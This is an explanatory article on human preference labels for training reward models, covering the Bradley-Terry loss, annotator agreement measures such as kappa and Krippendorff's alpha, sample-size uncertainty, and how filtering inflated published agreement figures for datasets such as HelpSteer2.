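# Annotator agreement and fatigue in preference data for reward models, and when to discard labelled batches

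## Preference labels, reward models and batches

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and predicts, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better, and sometimes by how much. Developers then use the reward model in place of annotators to score far more responses than people could read, and a training procedure adjusts the assistant towards responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

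People do not make these judgements very consistently. The annotators who produced the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Random choices would have given 50%. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from carelessness or tiredness, and some from honest differences about what makes a good answer. A developer who receives labels from a contractor cannot tell the two apart by reading them, but still has to decide whether to train on the labels, pay to have some redone, or discard them.

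### One pair, from prompt to training step

In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The prompt and the two responses make a pair, which is the item an annotator labels. The annotator reads both and picks A.

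Most interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Meta's annotators had four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, offered three strengths in each direction, plus an option for pairs where neither response was valid. Some scales allow a tie, while others make annotators pick a response even when they cannot tell the two apart. Before training, developers usually reduce the answer to the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the companion textbook, that the label can be good even if both responses are wrong.

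Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then run the model on the prompt twice, once with each response, to get two scores, a and b. The difference a − b is the reward margin.

To connect margins to choices, developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network outputs numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as e raised to the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^a then gives:

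P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function of the reward margin. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.69, and since the annotator did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The training step adjusts the model's weights to increase the margin, by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, the loss would have been 1.17, and the step would have reduced the margin by an amount proportional to 0.69. A label that contradicts the model's current scores therefore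 changes the margin more than a label that confirms them, which is one reason wrong labels matter.

Adding ten to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a raw score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. If seven annotators in ten prefer A, the margin that minimises the average loss is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85; if all ten prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The Bradley-Terry model in effect treats a split vote as evidence that the two responses are close in quality. That is reasonable if annotators share one standard and apply it noisily, but much less reasonable if they hold two different standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry is still the most common choice.

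Reward model training usually ignores how strongly an annotator preferred one response. For Llama 2, Meta used this information by subtracting an extra amount from the score difference in the loss when the preference was strong, so that the model had to score those responses further apart. Lambert reports that Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

### Where people still do the judging

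As of 2026, preference labels don't have to come from people. In mathematics a program can check which answer is correct, and in many other domains developers have a second AI model compare the responses, a method called AI feedback. Human labels are used mainly where there is no right answer to check, as in Lambert's example in *Lecture 8* of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The leading laboratories have not made public how they currently divide the work between people and AI judges. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even with the strongest models in house, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that human labels were still valuable.

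Recent research projects often mix sources of labels. To build *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, researchers scored responses by rule where a rule existed and with an AI model otherwise. A person then checked each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where that person agreed. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each search answer alone, on criteria including factual grounding and safety, and then rank the answers side by side.

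Asking people is most clearly justified when the judgement depends on who is judging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal history and one without. An AI judge that could see the same history predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

### How labels arrive, and why most pairs get only one

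Developers often buy labels from a data vendor, which recruits and manages the annotators. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it from the buyer's side, the two parties first agree on instructions, usually an intricate document full of priorities and corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels weekly for about six weeks. In one example, the contract is for roughly $500,000. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early deliveries, while everyone is still working out what the task is.

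Each delivery of labels is a batch, which the buyer can accept or reject as a whole. (Engineers also use "batch" in an unrelated sense, for the few hundred pairs that go through a single training step.) *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that projects evaluate each batch and then retrain annotators, rewrite guidelines or send labels back before starting the next one.

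Working in batches also keeps the preference data current as the assistant improves. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, and the assistant improved during that time. A reward model trained on last month's responses can quickly lose accuracy on this month's, so Meta kept gathering new pairs from the latest version. These changes make it harder to compare batches over time. If agreement falls between the third batch and the ninth, the annotators may have got worse, or the paired responses may have become harder to tell apart.

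Most pairs in a batch have one label from one annotator, because labelling one pair three times costs about as much as labelling three pairs once. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected a single label "to maximize label throughput". Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. These results don't show whether it is better to collect more labels per pair or to label more pairs, because the first measures label agreement and the second measures model accuracy.

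Training on one label per pair is so common that *ResponseRank* (2025), which used a dataset with four labels per pair, drew one at random to imitate ordinary practice. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, required three to five annotators per pair, kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. They acknowledge that this filtering contributes to their high agreement figures. The figures therefore describe the cleaned dataset better than they describe the annotators.

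### Overlap sets, gold pairs and anchor pairs

A single label gives no hint of whether another annotator would have said the same. Buyers therefore reserve part of the work for checking.

An overlap set consists of the pairs in a batch that several annotators label independently. In OpenAI's summarisation project, about 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from such a shared pool. In a small academic study, every pair can be in the overlap set. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity (not preference), with three annotators on each pair.

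An overlap set cannot reveal an error that all the annotators share. To detect one, a buyer needs to mix gold pairs, which experts have labelled in advance, into the ordinary work without identifying them to the annotators. Good gold pairs are hard to find. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing summaries, so one researcher's opinion on a close pair is too unreliable to justify dismissing an annotator. Gold pairs work best when one response is plainly better, for instance because the other contains a factual error.

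Anchor pairs are repeated in successive batches so that the buyer can compare labels on the same material over time. OpenAI used a similar check. Most of its batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and human-written summaries, and it tracked how often annotators preferred each source. The rate stayed roughly constant. Because OpenAI repeated the type of comparison rather than the identical pairs, some changes in the rate could come from the particular posts in a batch. Anchor pairs remove that source of noise, but annotators may remember their earlier answers.

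### Agreement, reliability, validity and consistency

People use these words loosely, and a batch can do well on one and badly on another.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different annotators give the same pair the same label, or how close their labels are. If two annotators label ten pairs and match on eight, their agreement is 80%. Two people guessing at random would match on about five, so coefficients such as kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement.

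Reliability is a ratio. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define it as the variability between the things being measured divided by the total variability of the measurements. Suppose annotators score preference strength from −3 to 3, and their personal quirks and random wobbles contribute a variance of 0.3. In a batch where the pairs really do differ, with a variance of 2.7, reliability is 2.7/3.0, or 0.9. Give the same annotators a batch of near-ties, where the true variance is only 0.1, and reliability drops to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. They are exactly as careful as before, but there is little left for them to detect. (Some writers on text annotation use "reliability" more broadly, to cover stability over time and accuracy as well.)

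Validity is the degree to which labels measure what they are meant to measure. If the instructions ask for the more accurate response and every annotator picks the longer one, agreement is perfect but the labels are invalid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar problem in earlier OpenAI work, which produced summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that when the same annotators both train a model and grade it, good grades show only that the model has learned to please them.

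Intra-annotator consistency is how often an annotator makes the same judgement when shown the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs a second time, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). Under a simple model, a person who chooses their own settled preference 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Participants repeated choices they had first marked "much better" more often (34 of 46) than those marked "slightly better" (17 of 29), but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

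### What can lie behind a surprising label

Suppose the stored label for the blue-sky pair favours response B, the vague one. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or may have been three hours into a shift and skimming. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list fatigue and distraction among the causes of inconsistent labels, along with satisficing, which means settling for a quick answer over a considered one. Rest relieves this kind of fatigue, but it doesn't correct drift, where an annotator's standard may have moved towards casual answers over several weeks. The instructions may be at fault if they tell annotators to prefer "simple" responses without specifying whether that means short words or less content. Or the annotator may dislike jargon and think that most people asking about the sky do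 too, which is a difference of taste and arguably not an error.

For the goldfish poems, another likely explanation is that the pair is close. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the human label on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", barely above chance. In OpenAI's summarisation project, annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed with each other about 95% of the time, which suggests that a fair amount of disagreement comes from things people overlooked or read differently, and less from fixed taste.

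A single label looks the same in all these cases, but asking the annotator again can help tell them apart. An annotator who reverses the choice the next morning probably slipped, was tired or faced a close pair. If the annotator repeats the choice while colleagues keep choosing A, a different taste or a different reading of the instructions is more likely.

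## Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is easy to calculate when two annotators have labelled every pair in an overlap set. When three annotators have labelled a pair, one compares their labels two at a time. If two chose A and one chose B, one of the three comparisons matches, so the agreement for that pair is one third.

Even this simple count depends on how one treats ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students relabel 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Two students judged each pair, and they could answer that neither response was better. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, but agreement rises to 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any other answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI left out every comparison where either person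 was indifferent.

Percentage agreement also depends on the number of options. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. In the later summarisation project, researchers chose between two texts and agreed 73% of the time. Guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Relative to chance, the two groups agreed about equally well, since the first covered 35 of the 75 points between guessing and perfect agreement (0.47) and the second covered 23 of 50 (0.46).

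### Kappa on a two-by-two table

That fraction is a kappa coefficient:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The versions of kappa differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two annotators who have both labelled the same items, and it uses how often each of them chose each option. Suppose annotators X and Y label the same 100 pairs, with one response on the left of the screen and one on the right:

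| | Y picks left | Y picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X picks left | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| X picks right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 38 + 35 = 73 of the 100 pairs. If their choices were independent, both would pick left on 0.50 × 0.53 = 26.5% of pairs and both would pick right on 0.50 × 0.47 = 23.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

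Because X picks each side half the time, chance agreement here would be 50% whatever Y did. Randomising the order of the responses pushes every annotator towards an even split, since the better response is then on the left about half the time. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people who saw responses in random order preferred the second one almost exactly 50% of the time. (One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred it over 60% of the time. Even so, two judges who each chose it 60% of the time would agree by chance only 52% of the time.) With chance agreement at one half, the formula reduces to:

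kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) gives four percentages for how often people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive, each with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. The agreement rates were 56.0%, 58.4%, 51.5% and 58.3%, and the alphas were 0.118, 0.164, 0.031 and 0.160. Doubling each rate, written as a proportion, and subtracting one gives 0.120, 0.168, 0.030 and 0.166, close to the published alphas.

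For a plain two-way choice in random order, kappa adds almost no information to the percentage agreement. Its scale is still useful because 56% agreement can sound high, while the equivalent kappa of 0.12 makes it clear that agreement is only slightly above chance.

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

The shortcut fails when most labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI model should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, because an annotator who accepts everything agrees with a colleague exactly as often as the colleague accepts, so kappa was 0. On another question they agreed on all 400 situations, and the table has no kappa, presumably because every answer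 was the same, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. But on whether a preference applied to a situation, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985, because those answers split about evenly.

The first check has a kappa of 0 because it contained almost no bad pairs, so the score doesn't show that the check went badly. The check also provides no evidence on whether these annotators would both notice a bad pair. A buyer who wants to know that has to add some bad pairs.

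Less extreme skew is common when people or models judge one response at a time. For *LegalRewardBench*, the legal test set, four AI judges rated whether the retrieved documents supported each response, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports raw agreement of 84.3%. But 86% of responses fell into the "fully supported" category. Two judges who chose that category at random 86% of the time would both choose it for 74% of responses, and the other three categories add one or two percentage points of chance agreement. Kappa is therefore between about 0.35 and 0.38. The disagreements mattered less than this kappa suggests, since only 1.2% of pairs reversed direction when the researchers rebuilt the preference labels from the separate judges' ratings.

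The way labels are coded can also create skew by accident. Suppose two annotators compare outputs from a new model and an old one, and agree on 80% of pairs. If the labels are "left" and "right" and the order is random, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. Now suppose each annotator preferred the new model 80% of the time, and an analyst recodes the same choices as "new" or "old". Chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.375. A similar effect probably lowers the kappa in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), where three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose an image rather than a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.68 if chance agreement were 0.5. The published kappa is 0.49. It counts ties as a third label, and the researchers had recoded each label as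 the preferred model, with one side usually winning.

For pairwise preferences, it seems best to calculate kappa on the randomised positions and to report it with the percentage agreement and the frequency of each label.

### Several annotators and several grades

Real overlap sets are rarely as simple as two people labelling the same hundred pairs. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) reviews the main extensions of kappa. Cohen introduced a weighted kappa for ordered grades in 1968, and Fleiss extended kappa to more than two annotators in 1971.

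Fleiss' kappa suits a design where every pair gets the same number of labels but not necessarily from the same people. Observed agreement is the average over all two-at-a-time comparisons of labels, as above. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each option in everyone's pooled labels, so the calculation ignores differences between annotators' habits. Fleiss' kappa also treats labels as unordered categories, so "slightly better" against "much better" counts as a full disagreement.

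Quadratic-weighted kappa accounts for degrees of disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance between two annotators' grades to the average squared distance expected by chance, which makes it a close relative of the intraclass correlation. On a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), grades of −3 and 3 have a squared distance of 36, while grades of 1 and 2 have a squared distance of 1. This weighting is sensible if the strength of preference matters. But grades of −1 and 1, where the annotators prefer different responses, have a squared distance of 4, the same as grades of 1 and 3, where they prefer the same one. A buyer whose annotators differ mainly in how strongly they state their preferences would get a low weighted kappa, even though the labels are good for training a reward model on the direction of the choice alone.

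Krippendorff's alpha turns the calculation around, starting from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The distance measure depends on the type of label: 0 or 1 for unordered categories, squared distance for numbers, and a rank-based distance for ordered grades. For the table above, observed disagreement is 0.27. Pooling both annotators' labels gives 103 lefts and 97 rights, and two labels drawn from these 200 without replacement differ with probability 0.502. Alpha is therefore 0.462, nearly the same as kappa.

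*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* proposes alpha as the standard measure because it works for any number of observers, any type of scale and data with gaps. This suits most commercial overlap sets, where one pair has three labels, the next has five, and hundreds of annotators each contribute a few. Dsouza and Kovatchev switched to alpha when they combined four labels per pair on an ordered scale. For HelpSteer2, a dataset described below, Nvidia's researchers chose weighted Cohen's kappa over Fleiss' kappa and alpha because few of their about 1,000 annotators had labelled the same items. This reasoning is odd, since sparse overlap is a problem for Cohen's kappa but not for alpha. With that many people, "the first annotator" in the kappa calculation presumably just means whoever is listed first in the file.

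When annotators choose between two options shown in random order, all of these coefficients are close to twice the proportion of agreement minus one. The choice of coefficient starts to matter when the data include ties, graded ratings or missing labels.

### From agreement to accuracy

A buyer would usually rather know how often annotators are right than how often they match. Under a simple model one can get from one to the other. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

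agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling this and subtracting one gives (2p − 1)², so kappa on balanced labels is (2p − 1)², and therefore:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies that annotators are right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 76%. Labels can therefore look nearly worthless on the kappa scale and still be right about three times in four.

The 63% is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, describes this agreement as poor. The 76% figure assumes that both groups were equally accurate. If one group is right with probability p and the other with probability q, then 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The crowdworkers would therefore be right 69% of the time if the researchers were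 right 84% of the time, and 63% of the time if the researchers were never wrong.

OpenAI's summarisation data allow a rough test of the model. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which suggests that each was right 84% of the time. A single annotator agreed with them 72% of the time, which then implies an accuracy of about 82%. Under the model, a majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% the project measured. This is encouraging, but the researchers' own agreement is uncertain by four points either way, so the test isn't very demanding.

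The assumptions are still wrong, and they are wrong in ways that matter for how one uses the answer.

**Shared errors.** Annotators who misjudge a response for the same reason still agree. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, because they weren't checking facts. Suppose 10% of pairs fool everybody and annotators are right 84% of the time on the rest. Agreement is then about 76%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, but true accuracy is about 76%. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If their errors had been random and balanced,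 removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

The formula overestimates annotators' accuracy when pairs differ in difficulty. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs from the OpenAI data that each had 22 votes. One split 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. If every annotator were right 83% of the time on every pair, an even split would turn up about three times in ten thousand. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, agreement is 75% and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but annotators are right only 75% of the time. The error always goes in this direction because agreement depends on the average of (2p − 1)² across pairs, which is at least the square of the average of 2p − 1.

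Agreement varies with the annotators as well as with the pairs being compared. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) calculated kappa for every combination of six trained annotators who were choosing the best of five summaries. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.74, with an average of 0.59, and one annotator was responsible for most of the low ones. The average fell to 0.46 when the same people used a new interface that also asked them to rank several summaries, then rose to 0.52 over the last hundred items as they got used to it. A single average for a batch would hide both the unusual annotator and the learning period.

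**No right answer.** If 84% of people prefer short answers, 16% prefer long ones, and everyone applies their own taste perfectly, agreement is again 73%. Nobody has made a mistake, and p is the share of people in the majority. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most disagreement in two preference datasets to differences of this kind.

Changing the question can also change annotators' apparent accuracy. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% on a single overall preference. The formula would put their accuracy at 81%, 79% and 74%, but a more natural explanation for the drop is that the overall question left each person to decide how much safety counts. The students who labelled *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons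 and 86% of harmlessness comparisons.

The converted accuracy is best treated as an upper bound on how accurate the labels are. It is still worth calculating, mainly because it keeps people from assuming that 73% agreement means 27% of the labels are wrong.

### Agreement with a majority is a different number

Some published percentages compare one judge with the majority vote of several others. These are higher than the agreement between two individuals because the majority makes fewer mistakes. If each annotator is right 84% of the time, two annotators agree 73% of the time, but one annotator agrees with the majority of three others 79% of the time.

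This matters most when comparing AI judges with people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people each compared 400 pairs of responses for talking with someone who has dementia. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. An AI judge had a kappa of 0.64 against the human majority, but this does not establish that the AI was more reliable than a person, because the first figure measures agreement among individuals and the second measures agreement with a majority. *STATe-of-Thoughts* likewise reports that an AI model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while individual people agreed with each other 56% of the time. It also reports a fairer test, which removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the AI with the remaining people. The AI did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of comparisons. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, also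 reports leave-one-out agreement for its human annotators, at 67.0% with four annotations per pair.

### Fifty overlap pairs are too few

All these figures are estimates from samples. If two annotators each label n overlap pairs, the standard error of their agreement A is approximately √(A(1 − A)/n). For 73% agreement on 50 pairs, that is 6.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 61% to 85%. The interval for kappa is twice as wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.7 around an estimate of 0.46. The annotators' accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 92%.

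A buyer learns very little from a drop in kappa from 0.55 to 0.40 between two batches with 50 overlap pairs each. Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus 0.10 takes about 300 pairs, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes about 1,200. A third annotator on each pair helps somewhat, but three labels on 50 pairs aren't 150 independent observations, because a hard pair is hard for everyone. With more than two annotators, the safest way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole pairs at random many times and measure how much the coefficient varies.

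Well-known figures also have this problem. Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, but it is based on about 320 comparisons, so the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.37. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually poor, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers who publish a kappa usually label its strength, and the label usually comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On their scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They wrote it to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists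 agreed on 43% and 48% of patients, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". Almost fifty years later, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* uses the same scale to describe its 0.52 as moderate.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter, at 0.8 for relying on data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. They come from content analysis, where researchers code material such as newspaper articles and television programmes, and began as a reporting policy for one television project in the 1960s. For a two-way preference, 0.8 means 90% agreement. *Measurement in Health and Disease* includes data on 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who answered the question "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" twice, once on a form and once in an interview. Their answers matched for 86 of the 94, giving a kappa of 0.80. To reach Krippendorff's upper threshold, annotators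 choosing the better of two poems would have to agree with each other as well as these children agreed with themselves about whether they had smoked.

Kappa also depends on the number of options, so the same value can mean different things on different scales. Annotators who are right 85% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other options, have a kappa of 0.49 with two options and 0.69 with ten. Landis and Koch's labels for these values are "moderate" and "substantial", although the annotators are equally accurate in both cases. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. For reward models, a threshold should therefore be based on how a given level of error affects the trained model, and none of the usual cut-offs are set this way.

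### Why HelpSteer2 has so many kappas

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have the most detailed and most confusing published record of agreement for preference data. The kappas reported for HelpSteer2 include 0.389, 0.465, 0.489, 0.706, 0.791, 0.843 and 0.878. All of them are quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappas, but no two measure exactly the same thing.

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness. Kappa for these scores was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after a round of improvements and 0.791 after a final filter. The same annotators also said which of two responses they preferred and how strongly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published those answers and reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after filtering and 0.878 after removing ties. Zhang and colleagues later restored the helpfulness annotations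 that the filters had removed and subtracted one response's score from the other's to get a preference. Kappa for these derived preferences was 0.389.

The lowest figure is low partly because it comes from subtracting one score from another. The difference contains the errors in both scores, and two decent responses may differ only slightly in true quality. Subtraction also loses information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators asked directly for a preference still had a consistent one in 45.5% of cases.

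The three figures for unfiltered or barely filtered labels are fairly close, at 0.389, 0.465 and 0.489. The large differences between HelpSteer2's kappas come mostly from filtering.

### What filtering does to kappa

HelpSteer2-Preference used much the same filter as its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. Each pair had three to five labels on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three closest labels and removed the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than two points. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be removed. The researchers also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. They concluded that removing outlying annotations is an effective way to improve agreement, and that the final agreement figure suggests good reliability.

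This kind of filtering raises agreement on any labels, even random ones. Suppose five people each flip a coin to choose between A and B for each pair of responses. At least three of them will always match, so if we keep the three most similar labels for each pair, those labels always agree. Since A and B are equally common, kappa is 1. With four people, the three most similar labels are unanimous 62.5% of the time, and kappa is 0.5. With three people, no labels are removed and kappa is 0, as it should be for random labels.

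HelpSteer's graded scale doesn't prevent this. Among five labels, at least three favour the same response, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart, so the limit on spread cannot remove a pair that has five labels, however much the annotators disagree. In HelpSteer2, each response started with three annotators, and two more joined only if the first three disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness.

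The limit on spread inflates kappa even with only three labels per pair. If three people choose at random among the six grades, 28% of pairs fall within the limit, and the weighted kappa on those pairs is 0.83. Removing the pairs that average to zero raises it to 0.86. The published values are 0.843 and 0.878. If the software counts steps between neighbouring grades instead of points, the random-choice figures are 0.76 and 0.77.

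Nvidia's annotators were not guessing. If they had been, the raw kappa would have been 0 instead of 0.489, and the filter would have removed 72% of the pairs with three labels, whereas it actually removed 10% of all pairs. The filtered kappa adds almost no further evidence, because random labels can have a kappa close to it after filtering.

The rise in HelpSteer2's kappa for helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret. The researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines for difficult cases during that period, which could well have made the labels better. But they also kept only the three annotations that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which would have raised kappa anyway. By the end they had excluded about half of all annotations. The published figures are not enough to tell how much of the rise came from better labels and how much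 from this filtering.

Other projects filter in similar ways. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which their two students disagreed most, about an eighth of the total. Weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the result as a high-quality dataset, although the remaining labels were unchanged. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion in video, collected 1,000 comparisons with three annotators each and kept the 380 on which all three agreed, so agreement on that test set is perfect by construction.

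Filtering can be justified, particularly for a test set that needs clear answers. But a buyer should also ask for the coefficient before filtering and how many labels the vendor removed.

### Reported figures

Outsiders cannot check annotator agreement in many preference datasets. HH-RLHF and PRISM, a collection of 1,500 people's conversations with AI models, both have only one annotator per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. Outsiders can measure agreement on those prompts, but annotators chose among four responses, so chance agreement is at least 25%.

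The table collects published figures. Where a source gives only a percentage, "≈" marks a value converted from it by assuming that annotators used all the options equally often. Figures dated before 2025 are historical and show how annotators labelled output from the weaker models of the time.

| Year | Source | What the figure compares | Agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers, best of four | 60% | ≈ 0.47 |
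| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators, ties left out | 72% | ≈ 0.44 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) | Training annotators; a separate group | 72.6%; 77.3% | ≈ 0.45; 0.55 |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (HH-RLHF) | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | ≈ 0.26 |
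| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness; safety; overall | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% | ≈ 0.38; 0.33; 0.23 |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Helpfulness; harmlessness | 70%; 86% | ≈ 0.40; 0.72 |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores at three stages | – | 0.465; 0.706; 0.791 (weighted) |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Raw; filtered; without ties | – | 0.489; 0.843; 0.878 (weighted) |
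| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Differences in scores, unfiltered | – | 0.389 (weighted) |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four annotators, unfiltered | – | 0.268 (weighted) |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Four subsets, filtered | – | 0.857 to 0.897 (weighted) |
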